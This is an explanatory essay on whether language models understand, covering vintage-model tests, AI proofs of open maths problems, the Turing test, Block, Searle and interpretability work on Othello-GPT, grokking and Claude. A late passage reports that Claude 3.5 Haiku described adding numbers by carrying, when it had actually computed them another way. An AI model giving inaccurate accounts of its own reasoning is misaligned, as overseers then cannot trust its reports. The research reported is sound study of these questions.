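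Zahavy acknowledges that some of Einstein's work seems within a model's reach. A model could find that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, fits badly with the physics of electric and magnetic fields. It could also derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly thought the equations didn't reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. The mistake set them back two years, and Zahavy thinks a program could find it by systematically dropping one assumption after another. But he thinks a model couldn't come up with Einstein's assumptions. Einstein did so by imagining physical situations, and Zahavy suggests giving AI a simulated physical world for the same purpose.

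Zahavy's argument does not fully support its title. Current models routinely perform abduction in Peirce's broad sense, which is inferring a cause from a surprising result. An agent does this when it reads an error message and guesses which line of code caused it. The argument therefore depends on the rarer kind of abduction, in which someone invents a new premise. Also, even if a model received no error signal about gravity during training, it could learn to resolve contradictions in other subjects and apply that skill to gravity.

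Hassabis's 1911 cutoff is too late to test the "jump" in Zahavy's argument. Einstein had his crucial idea, that acceleration is indistinguishable from gravity, in 1907 and published it in a review article that year, so the model could have read it. The test would then mostly cover the later work, which Zahavy thinks a model might manage. Testing the jump itself would require text that stops before 1907. Hla has trained a model on such text, *GPT-1905*, which has the same number of weights as GPT-1900 and used about 40 billion tokens.

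### Too weak to settle the question

No existing vintage model could be expected to pass either test. Luo and colleagues gave several vintage models difficult grade-school science questions, most with four options, so guessing gets about 25%. The table also shows how many events from before its cutoff each model could describe correctly after post-training.

| Model | Text ends | Weights | Science questions (base model) | Earlier events recalled |
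|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 13.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% | 20.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% | not tested |

If a model does no better than guessing on school science, its failure to discover quantum theory is not evidence about whether a stronger model could. A success would also be hard to interpret, because it would be more likely that the answer had leaked into the training text than that the model had worked it out.

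The modern wording of the questions accounts for some of the low scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in older English, GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM improved by about four percentage points. They still reached only 36% and 40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Larger vintage models are coming, but they will run short of text. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of this kind. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022. DeepSeek trained its newest large model on 33 trillion. The amount of text written before 1931 is fixed, so a vintage model as capable as those of 2026 would need to learn more from the same text.

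### Problems that nobody had solved

Current models can be tested on unsolved mathematics problems. As with problems published after a model's training cutoff, the answers were not in the training text, though people had written a great deal about the problems. AI solved many of these in 2026, including some of the most famous.

One is the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles that can be pictured as a large number of dials, each with settings from 1 to 10. Each rule connects two dials and matches every setting of the first with exactly one setting of the second, for example "three higher, counting around from 10 to 1". If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because the setting of one dial determines the setting of every dial connected to it. Each connected group therefore takes at most ten attempts.

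This method breaks down if even 1% of the rules have to be broken. A chain of forced settings soon passes through a bad rule, and there is no obvious way to tell which rule it was. The conjecture concerns how hard the problem then becomes:

For any small ε and δ, there is a number of settings for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules can hold at the same time from games where at most a fraction δ can.

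A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Assuming NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, with ε and δ both at 1%, no fast method could even distinguish a game where 99% of the rules can hold from one where only 1% can.

Many other results depend on this conjecture. Suppose we want to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even 88% is NP-hard. No one had proved or disproved the conjecture, and experts disagreed about whether it was true.

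On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of a conjecture in complexity theory, along with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify line by line. Such a proof needs a construction that turns any instance of a known hard problem into a game of dials. If the instance is solvable, some setting of the dials must satisfy nearly all the game's rules, and if it is unsolvable, every setting must fail nearly all of them. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the AI had invented a completely new construction.

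The model can't have replayed a proof, because there was none to replay. It could more plausibly have blended near matches, since its training text surely included decades of papers on related constructions. But Moshkovitz knew those papers and didn't recognize the central idea from them. The model must also have made every step fit the others, because Lean rejects proofs with gaps.

The conjecture was one of several successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder published on LessWrong in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any single year of that period was four.

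The same analysis found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. It therefore found no support for the idea that AI mostly searches through huge numbers of cases for counterexamples, which would require less insight.

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that claims of new science by language models are hard to refute, partly because outsiders can't search the training text to check whether a finding is new. This is a good objection when the finding is an obscure chemical reaction that somebody may have described in a forgotten thesis, but it is much weaker for a well-known conjecture. Specialists had watched the literature on unique games for 24 years, and a proof anywhere in it would have made its author famous.

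The proofs are much weaker evidence about pretraining. The systems that produced them had extensive post-training, including reinforcement learning, and could use far more computation on a problem than a chatbot uses on a question. We can't tell from the finished proofs how well a base model would have done with the same checker and as many attempts. Pretraining must have supplied much of the mathematics that reinforcement learning built on, but the new construction may have depended on skills the systems learned later.

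The proofs also don't refute Zahavy, who had already allowed that models could prove theorems from given premises. Khot had stated the conjecture and Lean could check whether a proof was correct, two advantages Einstein didn't have. Still, the proof makes the distinction between deduction and invention less sharp. Logic determines whether a construction works, but not which one to try, and choosing one that no expert had thought of seems at least close to the creative step that Zahavy says models lack.

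### Is solving problems the point?

On September 11, 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that this harms mathematics because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

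The proxy worked well while people were solving the problems. Someone who spent ten years on a conjecture usually gained ideas that other mathematicians could learn and use. A correct proof from a machine may settle the question without anyone gaining those ideas. The declaration warns against treating a solved problem as proof of understanding, for people or for models. It is about what mathematicians understand, so it doesn't imply that the model lacks understanding.

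Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied scientists at work for decades, thinks mathematics is the wrong place to look for the limits of AI. He was writing in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, just after OpenAI reported that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Collins grants that computers can make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where the rules are fixed or somebody has already cleaned up the data. These can include discoveries that people lack the speed or endurance to make. Chess, protein folding and mathematical proofs are all examples of closed spaces.

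Collins argues that researchers at the frontier of a science first have to agree on what counts as data. In the 1980s, people said that the program BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. But BACON received numbers that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate the pattern from the noise. Scientists settle what counts as data by arguing with one another, and they develop new language for what they find. Collins holds that language belongs to groups rather than individual brains, so a system that only analyzes what a group has written can imitate its members without helping to change how they speak.

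*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had chosen to ignore a paper from the fringe of their field. They relied on unwritten knowledge they had built up largely by talking to each other. A model that had only the published papers would have had much less reason to dismiss the fringe paper.

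This is a disadvantage for next-token pretraining, which can't learn from conversations that leave no trace in text. The argument that this limit is permanent is weaker. Scientists now discuss their work with models every day, and developers could train models on recorded meetings if the participants agreed. New language also doesn't always start with a group. The construction in the Unique Games proof was new to the people who knew the subject best, and they will need words for it. Whether those words catch on depends on the community, as it does for a term that a human mathematician invents alone.

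## What would count as genuine understanding?

Whether a proof or an exam score is evidence of understanding depends on what understanding is. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), a review that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, illustrate the problem with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances and returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION calculates

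d = ½ × g × t²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so for two seconds it gives 19.6 meters. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance.

One scientist might say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because it scores higher. Another might choose EQUATION because it contains the relationship between time and distance. They agree on every fact about the programs, but the first thinks understanding consists of good performance, while the second treats performance as indirect evidence of something inside the program. Chen and colleagues argue that people who don't state such assumptions will talk past one another.

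They also want people to specify which system a claim is about, whether language models in general, one trained model, that model with a search engine, or that model with the person prompting it. For example, if an assistant finds a proof with the help of a proof checker, the proof is evidence about the assistant and the checker together.

### Passing for human

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is which. If judges do no better than chance over many rounds, the machine passes.

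Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains the appeal of a test based on behavior alone. A boy who coughs may be faking a cold, because a cold is a hidden infection that causes the cough. But someone who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking fluency, because fluency is simply the ability to do that. People who accept Turing's test think intelligence is like fluency, while those who reject it think it is more like a cold.

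Language models now pass a version of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its prompt told it to adopt a humanlike persona, but 36% of the time without that instruction. They chose GPT-4o, which had no persona, 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that looks for key words and gives stock replies, 23%. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father.

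These comparisons suggest that the test doesn't measure understanding very well. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its weights, and ELIZA did about as well as a model that could write computer programs. The interrogators mostly made small talk. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026), the successful models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by showing how much they knew. Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

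More time may help judges tell models from people. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. However, that experiment used GPT-4, an older model, and UC San Diego reports that models also passed in 15-minute conversations.

### A table of every possible conversation

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no conversation could be enough, however long it lasted and however good the judge. He first made the behavioral criterion as strong as he could. Because judges can be gullible or prejudiced, he left them out and considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might type. He then described a machine that has this capacity:

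1. A team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite.
2. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence.
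4. The machine continues in this way until the hour is up.

The programmers could give the machine a consistent personality by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. It would then answer every question as sensibly as she would, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until we find out how he does it. If Block is right, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one is intelligent, so intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior. Block would still accept Martians with very different mental processes from ours as intelligent. He rules out only certain methods, such as looking up stored replies.

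An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences, so an hour-long test of 100 sentences would allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that this is irrelevant because he is attacking a view about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable exception refutes such a view.

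The size does affect what a real conversation is evidence of. Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, but adds a condition to the behavioral criterion to exclude it. The system must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This condition concerns the inside of the machine, but a conversation can still test it, because a long enough conversation would need a table too large for any physical object to hold.

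In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculated how many seconds of conversation a table could cover:

t = log₂(αr³) / β

Here r is the radius of the storage device in light-seconds, α is the number of bits that fit in a sphere with a radius of one light-second, and β is the rate at which conversation conveys information. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, β is 16.7 bits per second. Shieber imagined a device as large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than any particle. It would hold about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, so

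t = log₂(5 × 10¹⁸³) / 16.7 = 37 seconds

Signals also take time to cross the device, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. More generous assumptions raise the limit only slightly, because each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000.

GPT-4.5 kept up its conversations for five minutes, so it can't have been using Block's table. Real models don't even have room for most of their training text, as the storage arithmetic for Llama 3 showed.

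Shieber also worked out how much we can infer about a system's general ability from a limited number of questions. Suppose that we choose k questions at random from all possible ones, and the system answers at least three quarters of them well. If it could actually handle fewer than half of all questions, the chance of this happening would be below

e^(−k/16)

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. But real judges don't choose at random from all possible questions. Five minutes of small talk covers very few subjects, so it is weak evidence of what a model could do on others.

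Shieber acknowledges that ruling out the table doesn't establish intelligence either. ELIZA, for example, needs very little storage. Block suggested that a machine with a few stored conversations and tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. A similar worry about language models is that they blend near matches from their training text. A better behavioral test therefore uses questions unlike those in that text. EQUATION passes such a test because it can handle times that aren't in LOOK-UP's table.

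### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle raised an objection that applies to every computer program, however it works. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese locked in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, and the person follows the instructions to write replies so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. The person still doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, since it manipulates symbols according to rules without knowing what they mean.

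The most common reply is that the whole room may understand Chinese even if the person, who is only one part of it, doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorize the instructions, work outdoors and still not understand Chinese.

But a person following a language model's instructions would be doing billions of calculations, not looking up replies in a phrase book. Talkie, the vintage model with 13 billion weights, needs about 26 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, which would take a person more than 800 years at one per second without sleep. That person's ignorance of Chinese doesn't seem to be evidence of whether the whole process amounts to understanding, just as the fact that a single brain cell doesn't know Chinese isn't evidence that its owner doesn't.

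Shieber dismisses the Chinese room as an article of faith that no system could be intelligent if it merely manipulates symbols. That seems fair, because the story makes this conclusion feel natural but gives no separate reason to believe it. Searle said the room lacked intentionality, the property of being about something, but Shieber notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Searle really meant consciousness.

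### Symbols, an octopus and a four-year-old

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's worry into a more specific problem, which he called symbol grounding. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary would find that each definition led only to more unfamiliar symbols. Harnad proposed that some words have to be connected directly with what we perceive, and that other words can then build on them. For example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. Engineers could meet this objection, unlike Searle's, for example by giving the system a camera.

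The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020. In their story, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the people. Its small talk is convincing, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't help. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate.

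The octopus story combines a prediction, that a system trained only on text couldn't give useful advice about a bear attack, with a definition of understanding. The prediction held for GPT-2, which gave absurd answers when Bender and Koller asked it about the bear, but not for current assistants, which give sensible advice. The octopus had read only two people's messages, while a model's training text contains a great deal about bears, sticks and how people use them. The definition is harder to refute, because Bender and Koller can still say that the assistant doesn't intend to communicate anything, though this would make no difference to the person facing the bear.

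Yann LeCun's version of the objection is that text contains too little information about the physical world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that two million nerve fibers from the eyes each carry about 10 bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

At LeCun's count of two bytes per token, DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens come to 6.6 × 10¹³ bytes, about a seventeenth of what the child has seen.

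However, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much someone can learn from data. What a child sees hardly changes from one moment to the next, so most of the data is repetition, whereas writers usually leave out what readers don't need. People blind from birth learn about the physical world without this visual data, though they can touch things and move around. LeCun's objection would be more convincing if he identified facts that models can't learn from text, so that researchers could test models on them. It also applies less to the many current models trained on images as well as text.

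### Meaning from other words and other speakers

One reply to all these arguments is that words get much of their meaning from each other. Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, and Felix Hill, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that the meaning of a concept depends on how it relates to other concepts. To understand "bachelor", for example, a person has to connect it with "man" and "unmarried". Nobody can point to justice or the number minus one, but people understand both. If a model has learned how such words relate to each other, it has learned at least part of what they mean.

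Roles can't provide everything that understanding requires, because two different things can have exactly the same role. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Conversations with a different Alex, similar in all the relevant ways, would have left the therapist in exactly the same internal state. We might still want to say that it understands the Alex it has talked to and not the other one, even though only the therapist's history distinguishes the two.

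Some philosophers also appeal to history, replying that language models inherit the connection between words and things from the people who wrote their training text. We can use the name "Napoleon" to refer to a man we have never met because we learned the name from other speakers, who learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to people who knew him. These philosophers argue that a language model belongs to the same chain. Their critics reply that joining it takes perception or an intention to communicate, and that models have neither.

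The inherited connection also seems too easy to get. The distances in LOOK-UP's table are connected with real falling objects if somebody measured them. A printed biography of Napoleon is connected with him in the same way, but the book doesn't understand him. A chain of speakers can therefore explain what a model's words refer to without showing that the model understands them. Chen and colleagues treat the right kind of history as a possible requirement in addition to one about abilities or internal structure.

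If history matters, developers weaken the connection when they train models on text written by other models. Chen and colleagues give the example of model collapse, in which repeated training on generated text makes a model reflect the original data less and less accurately until it eventually fails.

### Three levels inside the model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding in how a model organizes information. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. Block's machine fails this requirement because it only searches a list of separate conversations. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels:

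- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts and can keep track of changes. A small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello came to track the position of the pieces.
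- *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule that produces them. Another small model learned sums that start again from zero at 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorized its training examples and later found a general method, much as Gwern Branwen had expected for ordinary addition.

To show that a model understands something, researchers have to show that it uses the information they find inside it. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, an expert might identify jet streams in the numbers of a climate simulation, but we wouldn't say that the simulation understands jet streams. Similarly, Chen and colleagues doubt that we would credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravity if their brain encoded the law but they often misapplied it. The bridge experiment is good evidence that the model uses the information, because changing the pattern changed the model's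 answers.

Beckmann and Queloz also think that models differ from people in using many mechanisms in parallel. People prefer to rely on a single principle once they have found one, but a model may keep using memorized examples and rough shortcuts alongside a general method, because pretraining preserves whatever helps it predict. The contrast isn't absolute, since most adults remember 7 × 8 but have to work out 17 × 18. Still, "Does the model understand addition?" may not have a single answer, because the same model could solve one sum by a general method and recall the next from memory. A correct answer from a model is therefore weaker evidence of how it will do on other sums than a correct answer from a person.

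### Explaining and using

The philosopher James Woodward connects understanding with the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. Suppose EQUATION accepts g as an input. It correctly predicts that an object on the Moon, where g is about 1.6 meters per second squared, falls 3.2 meters in two seconds. LOOK-UP can't make this prediction because its table contains only measurements made on Earth.

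On this view, being able to state the formula wouldn't be enough for understanding. On accounts based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, someone understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different situations, whether or not they can define it. A model that defines a concept correctly but can't apply it wouldn't understand the concept on either view.

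An explanation can be useful without being completely accurate. EQUATION's formula is false for any object that falls through air, but we still learn more about gravity from it than from LOOK-UP's table. Some philosophers conclude that understanding can rest on falsehoods, such as the assumption of frictionless surfaces in physics textbooks. Others reply that these idealizations help only because of what is true in them. On either view, finding that a model uses a simplified picture of the world wouldn't show that it lacks understanding.

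The same exam score can be weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person. A high score on the bar exam is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because people who can pass it usually have other relevant knowledge and abilities. GPT-4 also got a high score, but Chen and colleagues point out that it had no experience of legal work and may not generalize as a successful student would.

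They don't choose a single account of understanding, because people want different things from AI. Someone who uses a model as a tool may care only about its performance. A researcher who hopes to learn new chess strategies from a model needs to know what happens inside it, and a patient may want a therapist who knows what grief feels like.

### Does understanding come in degrees, and does it need consciousness?

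Understanding comes in degrees on each account that Chen and colleagues describe. If it depends on internal structure, a model that contains Newton's laws understands planetary motion more deeply than one that contains only Kepler's laws, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. If it depends on ability, a system understands more when it can handle a wider range of unfamiliar cases. If it depends on a system's history, more direct contact with a thing adds to understanding, so a model trained on pictures of strawberries may understand them better than one trained only on text about them. Searle's argument, by contrast, implies that no improvement to a program could give it any understanding.

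Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. They mostly dismissed the idea in earlier discussions, according to Chen and colleagues, but some have recently argued that consciously imagining things is essential. For example, we can know that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth and still learn something from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. But part of what we learn is how to answer further questions about the two sizes, and a system might be able to do that without any conscious experience.

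The case that understanding requires consciousness is more convincing when we want to understand other people. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't experienced it, even if she can define the word. Chen and colleagues suggest that even here, experience might be needed only to build the right internal model of love, and that the understanding would be the model rather than the experience. They also note that people often feel they understand something when they don't.

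There is no accepted way to measure consciousness, so anyone who thinks understanding requires it can't currently settle the question with an experiment. Asking a model whether it is conscious wouldn't help much, because its training text is full of people describing their feelings.

The table lists what would count as evidence under each criterion.

| Criterion | Evidence for understanding | Evidence against |
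|---|---|---|
| Humanlike conversation | Judges can't distinguish the model from a person, even in long conversations on difficult subjects | Judges can reliably identify the model |
| General ability | The model answers unfamiliar and reworded questions correctly | It succeeds only on questions close to its training text |
| No stored replies (Block) | The conversation is too long and varied for any table, or researchers find a general method inside the model | Researchers trace the replies to stored text |
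| More than symbol manipulation (Searle) | No behavior or program would be enough | The system does nothing except run a program |
| Connection with perception (Harnad, LeCun) | The model has trained on images or physical actions and predicts physical events correctly | It makes mistakes that sight or touch would have prevented |
| Intention to communicate (Bender and Koller) | The model chooses its words to achieve a communicative goal of its own | It only continues patterns in the form of language |
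| Roles of words | The model draws the right conclusions from related words | Its conclusions contradict each other |
| Inherited reference | A chain of speakers and writers connects the model's words with the things they name | No such chain exists |
| Internal organization | Researchers find concepts or rules inside the model, and changing them changes its answers as expected | They find only separate memorized cases, or structures that the model doesn't use |
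| Explanation and use | The model can say what would happen if things were different, and can apply its concepts | It gives good definitions but applies them wrongly |
| Conscious experience | No accepted test exists | No accepted test exists |

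## Do models build an internal picture of what text describes?

A list of moves from a board game doesn't show the board, but the positions of the pieces determine which moves are legal. If a model trained on such lists works out the position and uses it to predict the next move, it has a world model, an internal representation that tracks the state and rules of what the text describes. A model could instead predict many moves from patterns in the move order, such as which squares tend to follow which. The two models might produce almost identical output, so researchers have to examine their internal representations to tell them apart.

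### Reading activations and changing them

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but each input produces its own activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. At each token, they form a list h of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A probe is a small separate program that tries to read something from this list, such as whether a particular square holds a black disc. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

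score = w · h + b

by multiplying each activation by its own number in w, adding up the results and adding a constant b. Researchers set w and b using examples where they know the answer, then try the probe on new examples.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A list of moves already determines the board, so a complicated enough probe could work out the position by itself from activations that only repeat the moves. Running the same probe on an untrained network partly checks for this. The probe may also have found something that only correlates with the variable. Beckmann and Queloz point out that any good predictor contains such correlates of whatever produced its data.

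To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations while it is running. For example, they can replace black with white on one square:

new h = h − β × (pattern for black) + α × (pattern for white)

where α and β set the strength of the change. If the model then predicts the moves that would be legal with a white disc there, later layers must be using that pattern. Random changes of the same size serve as a control, since any large disturbance might alter the output.

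These interventions can also mislead. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that researchers can sometimes alter a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one part of the model, even when there is strong evidence that another part stores it. When researchers switch off a component, others may compensate, so the lack of an effect doesn't prove that the model wasn't using it.

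### A board reconstructed from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a straight line, so one move can change several squares, and a list of moves doesn't record those changes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on about 20 million games of random legal moves. The network had one token for each of the 60 playable squares, and the researchers didn't give it the rules or the layout of the board.

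Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal only about once in 10,000 moves. There are far too many possible games to memorize, and the network did almost as well when its training games used only three of the four possible opening moves.

Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong. Slightly more complicated probes got only about 2% wrong, compared with roughly a quarter on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the color of a disc in the activations and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The edits worked just as well for positions that can't occur in any legal game. The network could not have memorized what to play in those positions, so it must have been calculating legal moves from its representation of the board.

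The earlier linear probes failed because they classified discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe works well if it distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's. This is a sensible way to store the board, because the same rule then gives the legal moves for both players. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout, with very similar internal features.

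Othello-GPT had no post-training, so next-token prediction can produce a world model by itself. But all its training data came from Othello, a small world with fixed rules.

### From stored sums to a rule

Researchers have also watched a rule replace memorized answers in small networks. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the first example was found because a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on vacation. The network had seemed only to memorize its examples for a long time, then abruptly began to solve new ones, a change researchers call grokking.

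Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how the network does the sums in the previous section, which start again from zero at 113. It places the numbers around a circle, like a clock with 113 hours. Each step is 360/113 = 3.19 degrees, so 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2. These angles add up to 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the position of 13.

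The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

= (−0.997 × −0.692) − (0.083 × −0.722) = 0.750

which is the cosine of 41.4 degrees. It then scores every possible answer C by cos(A + B − C), which is highest for the right one. On this circle, however, 14 scores 0.998, and 13 scores only slightly higher at 1. The network therefore uses several circles on which neighboring numbers are farther apart. If it used three circles that put neighbors 14, 35 and 52 steps apart, 13 would score 3 in total and 14 would score −0.6.

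Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the calculation. They also found that during training the network first memorized its examples, then gradually built the circuit for the general rule, and finally removed the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the parts needed for the rule were in place before scores on new sums jumped, but interference from the memorized answers hid their effect. A model's test scores can therefore improve suddenly after a long period of gradual change inside it.

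Different training settings can lead to different circuits for the same sums, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Researchers may also miss a rule because they use the wrong tool to look for it. Networks seemed to have no tidy method for modular multiplication, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that they turn it into addition. When dividing by 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of a power of 3. Since 3² leaves 2 and 3³ leaves 6, the product of 2 and 6 leaves the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also leaves 5.) The network adds the exponents on a circle. Earlier researchers had arranged the numbers in their usual order instead of by exponent, which made a simple method look complicated.

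### Tracing answers through Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in public use, produced individual answers. They replaced parts of the network with an approximation made of features, which are patterns of activity that people can often interpret. They traced how these features affected each other, then tested their conclusions by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

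In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active as an intermediate step, and when the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a memorized association alongside the two-step route.

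In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of the second line, and it ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended with "green" and didn't rhyme. So a model that writes one token at a time can still select the last word of a line in advance and write toward it. Pretraining can produce this ability because the activations at one token also help to predict later tokens.

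To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated that the answer was around 92, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The feature for the final digits was also active in quite different contexts, such as working out the year a journal volume was published, so the model hadn't simply memorized this sum.

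When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. People explain addition this way in the text the model learned from, but the model had computed the answer differently. Its explanation was a prediction of what such explanations look like, and developers can't rely on explanations of this kind to find out how a model works.

The Anthropic researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through post-training, so we can't tell from these results how much of its planning or arithmetic came from pretraining alone.

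### Good directions from an impossible map

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and that continues until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move from more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

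They proposed a stricter test. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, the same continuations must be possible after both. They applied this test to models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each route gave the start, the destination and a series of directions such as north or southwest. Some models trained on the shortest routes or slight variations of them, while others trained on random walks.

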